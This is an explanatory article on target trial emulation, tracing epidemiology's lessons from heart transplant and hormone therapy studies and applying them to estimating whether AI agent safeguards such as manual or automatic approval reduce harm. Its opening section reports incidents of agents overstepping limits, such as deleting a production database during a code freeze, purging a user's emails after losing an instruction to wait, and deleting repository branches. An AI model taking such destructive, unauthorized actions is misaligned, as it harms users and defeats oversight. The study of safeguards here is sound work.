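# Target trial emulation with deployment data for estimating the effects of AI agent safeguards

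## What it means for an agent safeguard to have an effect

Target trial emulation is a method from epidemiology for estimating a treatment's effect when nobody has run the randomized trial that would measure it. The researcher writes a protocol for the missing trial, then imitates it as closely as existing records allow. Epidemiologists developed the method after several decades in which careless comparisons of medical records gave wrong answers about treatments. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has now made the same kind of comparison for software. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it used logs of its products in use to argue that one safeguard leads to fewer harmful actions than another.

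An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses much the same working definition. A session is one continuous piece of work that an agent does for a user, and it usually contains many actions. Deployment records are logs of sessions with real users.

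Most agent actions do no damage, but some can do serious harm. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes two cases. An agent from the software company Replit deleted a live production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Another agent, OpenClaw, purged the emails of a safety director at Meta, who said it had lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarized its conversation history. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes other cases from the company's incident log, including an agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. Of the 207 reported incidents and exploits in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 44% involved overwriting or corrupting files, 39% involved deletion and 17% involved leaked secrets. These are shares of reported cases,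 so they don't measure the rate of harm per session.

Some of this damage is permanent. According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), exact restoration is possible only if somebody saved the full earlier state, the person responsible already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup therefore cannot undo the leak of a password. Backups can fail even for ordinary files. In the paper's tests, restoring a saved copy erased work that someone else had added in the meantime. Irreversible actions seem rare. Anthropic had a model label actions that agents took through its public API, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that average rate, a thousand actions would still include eight irreversible ones.

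A safeguard is a check meant to stop an agent's harmful actions. The running example is two safeguards from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Under manual approval, the agent asks the user before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. Under automatic approval, which Anthropic calls "auto mode", a second AI model (the classifier) allows or blocks actions in the user's place.

### One session, two possible outcomes

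Suppose a developer turns on manual approval and asks an agent to tidy up a database, and the session ends with a table deleted. The choice of safeguard had an effect if the same session would have gone differently under automatic approval, but nobody observed how it would have gone.

Statisticians define effects in terms of potential outcomes. Let $Y=1$ if a session contains at least one harmful action, by an agreed standard and within an agreed period, and $Y=0$ otherwise. Session $i$ has two potential outcomes: $Y_i^{\text{auto}}$, the result if it runs under automatic approval, and $Y_i^{\text{manual}}$, the result if it runs under manual approval. The choice of safeguard has an effect on that session if the two differ. The log contains only one of them, and better logging would not recover the other because the session ran only once.

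Since the effect on a single session is out of reach, Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, a widely used textbook, turn to the average over a population. For the two safeguards, that average effect is

$$\Pr[Y^{\text{auto}}=1]-\Pr[Y^{\text{manual}}=1],$$

the risk of harm if every session ran under automatic approval, minus the risk if the same sessions all ran under manual approval. A negative number favors automatic approval. What a company can read straight off its logs is a different quantity. Writing $A$ for the safeguard a session actually had, it is

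$$\Pr[Y=1\mid A=\text{auto}]-\Pr[Y=1\mid A=\text{manual}],$$

which compares one set of sessions with another set.

Hernán and Robins use an imaginary family of 20 Greek gods, some of whom receive heart transplants, to show how far the observed difference in deaths can be from the average effect of treatment. Ten gods would die if all 20 had a transplant, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. Yet 7 of the 13 who received a heart died, compared with 3 of the 7 who did not, because the hearts went to sicker patients. Transplants also change the outcome for 12 of the gods, killing six who would otherwise have lived and saving six who would otherwise have died, which the average effect doesn't show. Similarly, a classifier and an attentive user could catch the same number of mistakes even if the mistakes they catch are quite different.

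The definition also requires a choice of comparison. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* argues that "the effect" of smoking a pack a day is meaningless without a stated alternative, because a pack a day causes lung cancer relative to not smoking and can prevent it relative to smoking two packs. The effect of automatic approval likewise depends on what it replaces. In Anthropic's early test, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorized. The company judged the classifier a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, but arguably a step back for people who read every request carefully.

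Manual approval varies from user to user. Some study each command and others click "yes" by reflex. Hernán and Robins raise the same difficulty about surgeons of unequal skill. If the result depends on who operates, "the effect of a transplant" has no single value until someone specifies the surgeon. A study of approval modes can estimate the effect of manual approval as people ordinarily practice it, but its answer then applies to those people and their habits. The definition of an effect also assumes that the safeguard on one session doesn't affect the outcomes of other sessions, which is doubtful when several agents work on the same code.

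### What random assignment adds

Suppose a coin toss decides the safeguard for each session. The two groups will then have similar proportions of sessions that touch live systems, and of sessions with careless users, vague instructions or no backups. They will also be similar in features that nobody thought to record. This makes the groups exchangeable, meaning that they would have had the same risk under the same safeguard.

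Exchangeability makes it possible to estimate the effect despite the missing outcomes. The sessions assigned to automatic approval show the risk under that safeguard, and the other sessions would have had the same risk if they had also run under it. The observed risk in the automatic-approval group therefore equals the risk if every session had automatic approval, $\Pr[Y=1\mid A=\text{auto}]=\Pr[Y^{\text{auto}}=1]$. The same argument works for manual approval, so subtracting one observed risk from the other gives the causal effect, apart from chance. This holds for an ideal trial, in which every session keeps its assigned safeguard and the investigators don't lose track of any.

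The probability of being assigned to manual approval can differ from one half and can vary between sessions. Investigators could send most production sessions to manual approval and most routine ones to automatic approval, as long as assignment is random within each kind of work. They would then compare the two approval methods within each kind and combine the results.

### Why the trial may be out of reach

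To measure a safeguard's effect compared with no safeguard, a company would need to withhold it from a randomly chosen group of sessions, called a holdout. Software companies routinely do this with new features. Doing it with agent safeguards is riskier, because the company can measure the difference in harm only by letting some harm occur. Suppose 1% of sessions end in harm without the safeguard and 0.5% with it. A trial would need roughly 4,700 sessions in each group to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting that difference. About 47 sessions in the holdout would end in harm, compared with 23 in the protected group. Apologizing to users and refunding them would not undo harms such as a leaked credential or a lost database.

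Obligations to customers can also prevent a vendor from randomizing safeguards. A bank may have promised its clients or its regulator that a person approves every change to a live system, and a vendor that randomly assigned whether approval was required would put the bank in breach. Claude Code already accommodates such arrangements. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, an organization can set the starting mode for its staff and remove automatic approval altogether.

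A holdout is also harder to defend once a safeguard is on for nearly everyone, because it then means taking protection away from people who have it instead of delaying when they get it. Anthropic, for example, made automatic approval the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, except where a user or administrator had chosen otherwise.

A trial of automatic against manual approval is easier to justify, because both groups keep some protection. But Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, so randomization would assign half of those sessions to automatic approval, against the company's advice. Some users would also switch modes mid-session, which takes only a keystroke.

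### Two equal safeguards that look unequal

That leaves the deployment records, in which users, administrators and default settings determined who got which safeguard. In this invented example, the two safeguards are equally effective. Under either one, the risk of harm is 2% in a production session, which touches live systems, and 0.2% in a routine session.

| Invented data | Production sessions | Routine sessions | Harmful sessions | Overall risk |
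|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100 + 10 = 110 | 1.1% |
| Automatic approval | 1,000 | 9,000 | 20 + 18 = 38 | 0.38% |

Automatic approval looks almost three times safer only because it was used for less dangerous work. Half of the manual sessions were dangerous to begin with, compared with a tenth of the automatic ones. The kind of work is a confounder, meaning that it affects both which safeguard a session gets and how likely the session is to end in harm.

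Real records probably show this pattern too. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work and automatic approval for long tasks, and users who follow that advice will generate records much like those in the invented table.

More data would not correct this error. With 10,000 sessions on each side, the usual 95% confidence interval for the gap of 0.72 percentage points runs from about 0.5 to 1.0, well above zero. A hundred times as many sessions would make the interval a tenth as wide, but it would still be centered on the same wrong estimate.

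Standardization does help. The analyst takes the risk within each kind of work and asks what the overall risk would be if both safeguards had faced the same mix. With $L$ for the kind of work, the standardized risk under safeguard $a$ is

$$\sum_{l}\Pr[Y=1\mid L=l,\,A=a]\,\Pr[L=l].$$

Of all 20,000 sessions, 6,000 (30%) are production sessions. Weighting the harm rates by this mix gives 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 0.2% = 0.74% for both manual and automatic approval, so the gap disappears. Assigning safeguards by a fair coin would have given about the same result, because each safeguard would have received about 3,000 production and 7,000 routine sessions, of which about 74 would have been harmful.

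Confounding can also make a harmful choice look good. If automatic approval instead doubled the risk, to 4% in production sessions and 0.4% in routine ones, its 10,000 sessions would include 40 + 36 = 76 harmful ones. The overall risk would be 0.76%, which still looks better than the 1.1% under manual approval. Standardizing to the common mix reveals the doubling, with risks of 1.48% under automatic approval and 0.74% under manual approval.

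Standardizing worked here because the invented records include the kind of work, which was the only confounder. The method assumes that sessions within each kind of work were assigned to manual approval at random, with a probability of five in six for production sessions and five in fourteen for routine ones. Real users' choices also vary with experience. Anthropic found that newcomers to Claude Code let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. If experienced users also keep better backups or write clearer instructions, then experience is a second confounder, and an analyst who adjusts only for the kind of work will mistake the effect of users' skill for an effect of the safeguard. Standardizing also requires an estimate of the risk for every kind of work under both safeguards. Where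 administrators have banned automatic approval in production, the records contain no sessions from which to estimate that risk.

Medical researchers have faced this problem for much longer. In *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, Hernán and Robins (2016) use "target trial" to mean the trial that researchers would run if it were feasible, ethical and timely. When it is not, researchers try to emulate it with existing records. If the emulation succeeds, the records yield the estimate that the trial would have given, except for chance. But it is difficult to tell whether it has succeeded without a trial to check it against. Research on agent safeguards faces the same question of when deployment records can stand in for a trial that was never run.

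## 1972 to 2008: heart transplants, hormone therapy and how records misled

Heart surgeons faced this question soon after the first human heart transplant, in December 1967. Nobody had randomized patients between a transplant and ordinary care, so early studies compared patients who had received a new heart with patients who had been accepted for the operation but never received one. The recipients lived longer, which looked like evidence that transplants worked.

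The gap in death rates was wide in the records of Stanford University's heart transplant program, which statisticians still use as a teaching example. *Understanding Landmarking and Its Relation with Time-Dependent Cox Regression* gives the counts for 103 patients on the waiting list. Of the 69 who received a heart, 45 (65%) died during follow-up, compared with 30 (88%) of the 34 who did not.

In 1972 the statistician Mitchell Gail explained why such a comparison is unfair. A donor heart could take weeks or months to arrive, and a patient had to survive until then to receive it. The transplant group therefore included only patients who had survived the wait, while anyone who died waiting was counted in the group without a transplant, even if surgeons had planned to operate.

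Epidemiologists now call that wait immortal time, meaning follow-up during which the outcome could not have occurred because of how the analyst defined the groups. *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) credits Gail with describing the resulting bias in transplant studies. The same bias can also arise outside medicine. Nobel laureates outlive other scientists partly because a scientist has to live long enough to win the prize. Similarly, an agent session that switches safeguards after an hour must have lasted at least an hour.

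### The arithmetic of the wait

An invented example shows how much the wait alone can bias a comparison between patients who received a heart and those who did not. Suppose 1,000 patients join a waiting list for an operation that has no effect on survival. In each half-year, 40% of the patients alive at the start die, whether or not they have received a new heart. No hearts arrive in the first half-year, so 400 patients die waiting. Half of the 600 survivors then receive a heart. Over the next six months, 120 of the 300 recipients die, as do 120 of the 300 patients still waiting.

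By the end of the year, 40% of the recipients have died, compared with 74% of the other patients (520 of 700). The operation appears to have cut the risk of death almost in half, even though it has no effect.

The table counts each patient alive at the start of a half-year as one half-year at risk. The rows use the same deaths and differ only in how they handle the recipients' first six months.

| Recipients' waiting time (invented data) | Deaths per half-year at risk, recipients | Deaths per half-year at risk, others | Ratio |
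|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as transplant time | 120 / 600 = 20% | 520 / 1,000 = 52% | 0.38 |
| Thrown away | 120 / 300 = 40% | 520 / 1,000 = 52% | 0.77 |
| Counted as untreated time | 120 / 300 = 40% | 520 / 1,300 = 40% | 1.00 |

Starting the recipients' follow-up on the day of the operation, as in the middle row, removes only part of the error. The other group still includes all 400 people who died waiting, but not the people who waited alongside them and survived the wait. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* makes the general point that excluding immortal time from follow-up does not fully remove the bias.

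The size of the error follows from a short formula. Let $T_1$ be the time that treated patients spend after treatment, $W$ the time they spend waiting for it, and $T_0$ the follow-up time of patients who never get it. If the death rate is a constant $\lambda$ and the treatment does nothing, $\lambda T_1$ deaths occur after treatment and $\lambda(T_0+W)$ occur without it. An analyst who counts the wait as treated time divides the first number by $T_1+W$ and the second by $T_0$. The ratio of the two rates is then

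$$\frac{T_1}{T_1+W}\times\frac{T_0}{T_0+W}.$$

It equals 1 only if nobody waits. In the example it is 300/600 × 1,000/1,300, or 0.38, as in the top row.

Nathan Mantel and David Byar published a remedy in 1974, which amounts to the bottom row of the table. A patient belongs to the untreated group until the day of the operation and to the transplant group afterwards. On each day when somebody dies, the analyst lists the patients who were still alive and notes how many of them already had a new heart. If transplants make no difference, the transplant group should suffer its proportional share of that day's deaths. Adding up these shares gives the expected number of deaths among recipients,

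$$E=\sum_t d_t\,\frac{n_{1t}}{n_t},$$

where $d_t$ is the number of deaths at time $t$, $n_t$ the number of patients alive just before then, and $n_{1t}$ the number of those who had a transplant. In the invented example, treating each half-year as a single step, the first contributes nothing, because nobody had a heart yet. The second contributes 240 × 300/600 = 120 deaths, exactly the number that occurred.

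Mantel and Byar's method compares patients who have survived equally long, but it doesn't make the choice of recipients random. If surgeons gave the hearts to the fittest people on the list, transplants would still look more effective than they were. Statisticians who reanalyzed the Stanford records, accounting for the time patients waited for a heart, did not find enough evidence to say that transplants prolonged life.

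The same limit applies to modern uses of the method. *Time dependent outcomes modeling in a real-world analysis* applied it to cancer patients in Hamburg, whose treatment began only after a panel of specialists discussed their tumors. Patients on the panel's top-priority drugs died at 0.80 times the rate of patients with no recorded treatment. The method accounts for the delay before treatment, but not for the possibility that some untreated patients were too ill to treat.

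### The same mistake with drugs

Researchers repeated the error Gail had warned about when they analyzed prescription records, as the epidemiologist Samy Suissa showed in a series of papers. Mittleman's Harvard lecture *Immortal Person-Time Bias in Observational Studies* (2026) describes an example that Suissa and three coauthors published in 2010, about statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, in people with diabetes. Follow-up began at a patient's first diabetes prescription, and the biased analysis defined statin users as people who took statins for at least a year at any time afterwards. It counted all the time before a patient reached that threshold as time on statins, though this could include years before the first statin tablet.

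About 43% of the time that belonged to non-users was counted in the statin group in this way. For a drug with no effect, the second factor in the formula alone would be 0.57, so with a constant rate of illness the drug would appear to prevent at least 43% of cases. When the analysts counted patients as users only from the time they qualified, much of the apparent benefit disappeared.

Mittleman also describes a review of eight cohort studies of statins in rheumatic diseases. All eight reported that mortality was 13% to 57% lower in statin users. Re-examination showed that several had counted the time before the first statin prescription as time on statins.

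### Hormone therapy and the heart

The error in the research on hormone therapy for menopause was harder to spot than immortal time, and it affected many more people. US prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, according to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*. Women took hormones to treat hot flashes and prevent bone loss, but doctors had also come to believe that hormones protected the heart. When researchers pooled the observational studies in 1998, women taking estrogen alone had 0.70 times the risk of coronary heart disease of women taking no hormones. The figure was 0.66 for women taking estrogen with progestin, a second hormone that protects the lining of the womb.

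One of the most influential sources was the Nurses' Health Study, which enrolled 121,700 American nurses in 1976 and has surveyed them every two years since. *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention*, by Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, followed 70,533 of them after menopause for up to 20 years. The risk of a major coronary event among current hormone users was 0.61 times the risk among women who had never used hormones (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.71). For estrogen plus progestin, the ratio was 0.64 (0.49 to 0.85).

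Grodstein and colleagues had adjusted extensively for confounding. Adjusting for age alone gave a ratio of 0.54, which rose to 0.61 after they adjusted for other risk factors, largely because hormone users were leaner and smoked less. Adding diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise raised it only to 0.64. A reader could reasonably have concluded that little confounding was left.

The one warning had come from a randomized trial in 2,763 women who already had heart disease. It found no overall benefit and an apparent rise in risk during the first year. Among the healthy nurses, however, women who had used hormones for less than a year had the lowest relative risk, 0.40. That figure was based on only nine events, and Grodstein and colleagues cautioned that their data were poorly suited to studying the first months of use.

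The Women's Health Initiative then tested the combined therapy in a randomized trial of 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, most of them healthy. It assigned 8,506 women to estrogen plus progestin and 8,102 to a placebo. The investigators stopped the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5, because harms outweighed benefits. Breast cancer led to the decision, but the heart result was more surprising. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported a hazard ratio of 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63) for coronary heart disease. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which two groups suffer an event, counting only people who have not yet had it. The absolute difference was small, with 37 cases per 10,000 women per year on hormones and 30 on placebo.

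Manson, Hsia and colleagues (2003) published the final figures a year later in *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease*. The overall hazard ratio was 1.24 (1.00 to 1.54), and the excess risk was concentrated at the start. In the first year, 42 women on hormones and 23 on placebo developed heart disease, a hazard ratio of 1.81. From the sixth year on, the hazard ratio was 0.70, although that estimate was imprecise.

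### How a snapshot of current users hides early harm

Many epidemiologists blamed the contradiction on confounding, since women who chose hormones tended to look after their health in other ways. But the Nurses' Health Study had also compared women at the wrong moment. Its analysts set each woman's hormone status for two years at a time, based on her latest questionnaire. If a nurse reported no hormone use in June 1986, started therapy in September and had a heart attack the following February, her heart attack was counted among those of women who had never used hormones. If she then stopped therapy before the next questionnaire, she would never have been recorded as a current user.

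The women counted as current users were a selected group. At the start of each two-year period, the analysts dropped anyone who had reported heart disease, so the current users who remained had all started hormones and not yet reported heart disease. Epidemiologists call such people prevalent users. The error that comes from comparing them with people who never started treatment is called prevalent-user bias.

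Suppose 10,000 women start a treatment and 10,000 similar women don't. The untreated group has 30 heart attacks a year. The treatment brings on attacks in vulnerable women, so the treated group has 60 in the first year and 25 a year after that, because some of the women most at risk have already had theirs. Over five years, the treated group has 160 attacks and the untreated group has 150. If a study enrolls the treated women after their first year, the count over the remaining four years is 100 attacks in the treated group and 120 in the untreated group. The ratio is 0.83, which makes the treatment look protective.

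The trial's own data show a milder version of the problem. *An Analytic Framework for Aligning Observational and Randomized Trial Data* (Toh and Manson, 2012) gives hazard ratios of 1.55 for the first two years and 1.07 for the years after that. Anyone with only the later records would have seen hardly any harm, even though random assignment had balanced the groups at the start. The low ratio from the sixth year on is weak evidence that long use protects the heart because, as Manson and colleagues warned, early events among susceptible women could have artificially lowered the ratio.

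Still, leaving out the first two years lowered the trial's estimate only from 1.23 to 1.07, still far above 0.64, so missed early harm can't fully explain the gap.

### Selection and misclassification

The transplant and hormone studies made related errors, which Hernán and colleagues distinguished in *A structural description of biases that generate immortal time* (2024). They argue that the name "immortal time bias" misidentifies the cause, because the analyst creates both the immortal time and the bias by selecting or misclassifying patients. Either mistake in handling the data could also bias a well-designed randomized trial.

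Suppose the data manager loses the first three months of follow-up, so the file includes only patients who survived those months. If the treatment killed some patients early, the treated group has lost its most vulnerable members and no longer resembles the control group. This is selection, because the analyst has in effect admitted only patients who survived three months after treatment began. According to *A structural description*, researchers often call this immortal time bias when the lost months still count as follow-up, and prevalent-user bias when follow-up is counted from the end of those months.

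Selection bias can also arise when patients survive but don't supply follow-up data. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* cites a comparison of two approaches to knee replacement that included only patients who supplied data a year after surgery. If the approach affected who replied, and those who replied would have recovered differently from those who didn't whichever approach was used, the result was biased.

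Now suppose the data manager keeps all the follow-up data but loses the list of treatment assignments. The trial had assigned 1,000 patients to a transplant as soon as a heart became available and 1,000 to no transplant. The operation again has no effect on survival, but this time there are enough hearts for everyone who survives the first six months. In each arm, 400 patients die in the first six months and 240 in the next six, so the true one-year risk of death is 64% in both.

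Without the list, the data manager sorts patients by whether they had the operation. The 400 who died waiting for a heart move into the "no transplant" group. The risk of death is now 240 out of 600 (40%) with a transplant and 1,040 out of 1,400 (74%) without. This misclassification favors the operation because the patients who change groups are the ones who died waiting. It cannot happen in a real trial as long as the investigators analyze patients in their assigned groups.

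The early transplant studies misclassified patients. The Nurses' Health Study had both misclassification and selection bias because it recorded hormone use only every two years. It counted some new users as never-users, and its current users were mostly women who had already survived the start of treatment.

### A cohort reanalyzed as a series of trials

In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalyzed records from the Nurses' Health Study to imitate the design and main analysis of the Women's Health Initiative trial. The team included target-trial methodologists and researchers from the nurses' study. To address the same question as the trial, they compared women who started estrogen plus progestin with similar women who didn't. The older analyses had compared women who were taking hormones with women who never had.

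They first restricted the cohort to women who resembled the trial's participants, which left 34,575. They then treated each two-year interval between questionnaires as the start of a small trial. Eligible women who began the combined therapy in that interval were initiators, and the rest were non-initiators. Each woman stayed in her group for the rest of that trial's follow-up, even if she later stopped or started the therapy. This copies the intention-to-treat analysis of a randomized trial, which compares people by assigned treatment, whether or not they keep taking it.

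A woman who did not start hormones in one interval could enter the next trial if she still qualified, up to a maximum of eight trials. Someone who started in her third interval would count as a non-initiator in two trials and an initiator in the third. The team pooled the trials, adjusted the standard errors because the same woman could appear more than once, and found little sign that the effect differed between trials.

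*Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic Research*, a commentary by Prentice, a statistician who worked on the Women's Health Initiative, notes that the team made fuller use of the questionnaires to estimate when each woman had begun therapy. This put many early heart attacks back in the right group. The team also had to adjust for differences between women who started therapy and those who didn't, because therapy had not been assigned at random.

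The hazard ratio was 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) for the first two years and 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) for the whole follow-up. The cohort had earlier seemed to show a reduction in risk of more than a third, but it now showed no overall protection and a probable early rise in risk. Toh and Manson later compared the two studies, using figures for the nurses that differ by a few hundredths from the 2008 ones.

| Hazard ratio for coronary heart disease (95% interval) | Randomized trial | Nurses' cohort, reanalyzed |
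|---|---|---|
| First two years | 1.55 (1.09–2.20) | 1.43 (0.92–2.23) |
| After two years | 1.07 (0.81–1.40) | 0.91 (0.72–1.16) |
| Whole follow-up | 1.23 (0.99–1.52) | 0.99 (0.80–1.22) |
| Less than 10 years since menopause | 0.89 (0.55–1.46) | 0.88 (0.63–1.21) |
| 10 or more years since menopause | 1.44 (1.10–1.87) | 1.13 (0.85–1.49) |

Many women in both studies stopped taking their hormones, so an intention-to-treat estimate is a poor guide to the drug's effect on someone who keeps taking it. In the trial, 42% of the hormone group stopped at some point. Hernán and colleagues also estimated the effect of staying on therapy. They stopped counting a woman when she departed from her group's treatment, and gave extra weight to similar women who had not. The hazard ratio for the first two years rose to 1.61 (0.97 to 2.66). Toh and Manson report a comparable calculation for the trial, which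 gave a higher hazard ratio of 2.36 (1.55 to 3.62).

### What the reanalysis left unsettled

Hernán and colleagues concluded that differences in length of follow-up and in time since menopause could largely explain the remaining gap between the trial and the cohort. Length of follow-up matters because, if the harm comes early, a study that follows women for longer averages it with more of the later years with less harm and gets a lower hazard ratio.

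The argument about menopause depends on the timing hypothesis, a biological claim that estrogen slows the build-up of plaque in arteries that are still fairly healthy but can trigger clots and ruptures where plaque is already advanced. If so, therapy would be safer for women who begin soon after menopause, and two unbiased studies with different proportions of these women would find different average effects.

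The evidence for this was suggestive at best. In the trial, the hazard ratio rose from 0.89 for women less than 10 years past menopause to 1.22 for those 10 to 19 years past it and 1.71 for those 20 or more years past it, but chance could have produced the trend. Among the nurses, the difference between earlier and later starters had a p-value of 0.08, or 0.01 after the adjustment for staying on therapy. Prentice thought the pattern needed study elsewhere because the trial had not clearly shown it. The mix of women also does not fully explain the gap between the trial and the cohort. Among women 10 or more years past menopause, the hazard ratio was still higher in the trial (1.44) than in the cohort (1.13).

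Toh and Manson's statistical tests found no significant difference between the two studies in any row of the table, but with intervals this wide, the tests would miss a substantial disagreement. A hazard ratio of 1.23 suggests that the therapy causes heart disease and one of 0.99 suggests that it makes no difference, but the data are too imprecise to show whether the studies agree. The nurses' estimate for the first two years would not have established harm on its own, because its interval includes 1.

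Some confounding probably also remained. For all women together, the nurses' estimate is lower than the trial's in both periods and overall, as would be expected if women who started hormones were still a little healthier than the adjustments allowed for, though chance could produce the same pattern. But it is hard to explain the shift from 0.64 to about 1 by better control of confounding alone, because the earlier analysis had already adjusted for the main risk factors and found that adding more barely changed the estimate. Most of the correction seems to come from changing who counted as a user, and from when.

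The Women's Health Initiative had also followed women who did not join its trials, and its investigators compared the two groups directly. Once they adjusted for the time since each woman had begun hormones, the results for heart disease agreed closely. The estimate for stroke remained lower in the observational group than in the trial, which Prentice took as a sign of remaining bias. Toh and Manson also questioned the agreement on heart disease, because follow-up of the observational group began when women joined the study and so missed heart attacks that occurred after they started hormones but before they joined.

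Prentice welcomed the 2008 reanalysis but objected to its criticism of intention-to-treat analysis. He wrote that researchers can be sure the groups are fully comparable at the start only in a randomized trial, and that weighting for women who stop treatment works only if researchers understand why they stop. He also wondered whether anybody would have found the early rise in heart disease without the trial. Hernán and colleagues could not answer that with their reanalysis, because they already knew the trial's result when they decided how to imitate it.

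## 2016 to 2026: the target trial protocol and its analysis

According to *Development of the TrAnsparent ReportinG of observational studies Emulating a Target trial*, the idea of using records to imitate an experiment dates from the mid-20th century, and Robins extended it in 1986 to treatments that change over time. In 2016, he and Hernán turned it into a general procedure in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*. The target trial's protocol has seven components, and the analyst has to work out how to emulate each one with the records.

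In their paper on immortal time from the same year, Hernán and colleagues illustrated the procedure with a trial of daily aspirin after surgery for colon cancer. The example uses the electronic medical records of five million people to estimate how aspirin changes a patient's risk of dying within five years.

### The seven components

| Component | Target trial | Emulation with medical records |
|---|---|---|
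| Eligibility | People one month past their first colon cancer surgery, with no earlier daily aspirin and no medical reason to avoid it | The same criteria, applied to codes for diagnoses, operations and prescriptions |
| Treatment strategies | Start daily aspirin now and keep taking it, or take none | The same |
| Assignment | Random, and patients know their group | Patients with an aspirin prescription at that point form one group and the rest form the other, with adjustment for confounders |
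| Follow-up | From assignment until death or five years | The same |
| Outcome | Death | Death, as recorded |
| Causal contrast | Intention-to-treat effect and per-protocol effect | Effect of starting aspirin, and per-protocol effect |
| Analysis plan | Compare five-year risks, adjusting the per-protocol analysis for the reasons people stop or start aspirin | The same, plus adjustment for differences at the start |

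Eligibility can depend only on facts that a recruiter could check on the day a patient joins, so it can't include a rule such as "took aspirin for at least a year afterwards". The analyst also needs records that go back far enough to show whether a patient took aspirin before joining. Some patients will later leave the database, perhaps because they changed insurers. No recruiter could have foreseen this, so the analyst includes these patients and stops following them when they leave, which statisticians call censoring.

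The target trial can only include strategies that people in the database followed, which rules out a placebo and close supervision of whether patients take their tablets. It is therefore a pragmatic trial, one that compares treatments under ordinary conditions.

According to *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry*, treatment assignment is the only unavoidable difference between the trial and its emulation. Doctors may prescribe aspirin because a patient has heart disease, which also raises the risk of death. The analyst has to adjust for every such factor, using its value at time zero. Hernán and Robins warn that confounding can be especially serious when a drug is compared with no treatment, as it is here, rather than with another drug.

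Death is a convenient outcome because a doctor's knowledge of the treatment doesn't affect whether a registry records the death. A diagnosis is harder to use. If doctors examine aspirin users more often than non-users, they will find more disease in the users even if aspirin has no effect on it.

The effect of starting aspirin is the closest equivalent of an intention-to-treat effect that can be estimated from records. As in the hormone studies, it is a poor guide for people who keep taking the drug if many others stop. The per-protocol effect, which is the effect if everyone stuck to their strategy, is more useful to them, but estimating it requires more data and stronger assumptions.

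### How eligibility, assignment and time zero come apart

In a well-run trial, a patient becomes eligible, is assigned to a group and starts follow-up at almost the same time. An analyst working with records has to choose these three times afterwards, and Hernán and colleagues describe four ways they can fail to coincide.

If the analyst starts follow-up a year after the operation and compares patients who have taken aspirin all along with patients who never have, both eligibility and assignment come before time zero. The analysis then misses every death in the first year, including any that aspirin caused. This is the prevalent-user bias that affected the hormone studies.

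The analyst may also require patients to meet a new criterion on the later date, such as having no recurrence of their cancer. Eligibility then coincides with time zero, but the choice of aspirin still came a year earlier. If aspirin affects recurrence, this criterion removes different kinds of patients from the two groups, in addition to those who died.

Follow-up can also start too early. An analyst might sort patients by whether they took aspirin at diagnosis and follow them from that day, but keep only those who were still alive a month after surgery. None of these patients can have died between diagnosis and the end of that month, so the period is immortal time. If aspirin affects who survives until then, the two groups are also no longer comparable.

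In the last case, eligibility and follow-up both begin a month after surgery, as they should, but the analyst counts patients as aspirin users only if they later fill three prescriptions. If that takes a year, every member of the aspirin group has survived a year. A patient who dies before filling any prescription counts as a death without aspirin, and one who dies after the first or second drops out of the analysis. The early transplant studies had much the same flaw.

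Such errors are common, and the resulting bias can be large. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 200 observational drug studies, more than 75% of which had at least one avoidable bias from a misaligned time zero. In one analysis, people who had taken statins for over four years had 0.23 times the odds of lung cancer compared with people who took none. The analysis grouped patients by how long they eventually took the drug and included people already taking it. When other researchers compared people starting statins with similar people not starting them, the hazard ratio for cancer was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.05).

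### Four assumptions

The groups may still not be comparable after the three moments are aligned. To interpret the result as a causal effect, the analyst also has to make assumptions about how patients came to take aspirin and what taking it involves. Let $A$ be the strategy a patient followed, $Y$ whether the patient died within five years, $Y^a$ whether the patient would have died within that time under strategy $a$, and $L$ the confounders measured at time zero.

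Conditional exchangeability means that, among patients with the same measured characteristics, those who started aspirin and those who did not would have had the same risk under the same strategy. In symbols, $Y^a$ is independent of $A$ given $L$. The assumption fails if doctors avoid giving aspirin to patients who look frail and the records contain no measure of frailty.

Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of following each strategy, so $\Pr[A=a\mid L=l]>0$ for every $l$ that occurs in the population. If doctors never give aspirin to people with stomach ulcers, the analyst can't learn from the records how those people would fare on it. The analyst then has to leave them out, and the answer doesn't apply to them.

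Consistency means that a patient who followed strategy $a$ had the outcome $Y^a$. This requires a well-defined strategy, so the protocol has to specify the dose of aspirin, just as a study of transplants may have to specify the surgeon.

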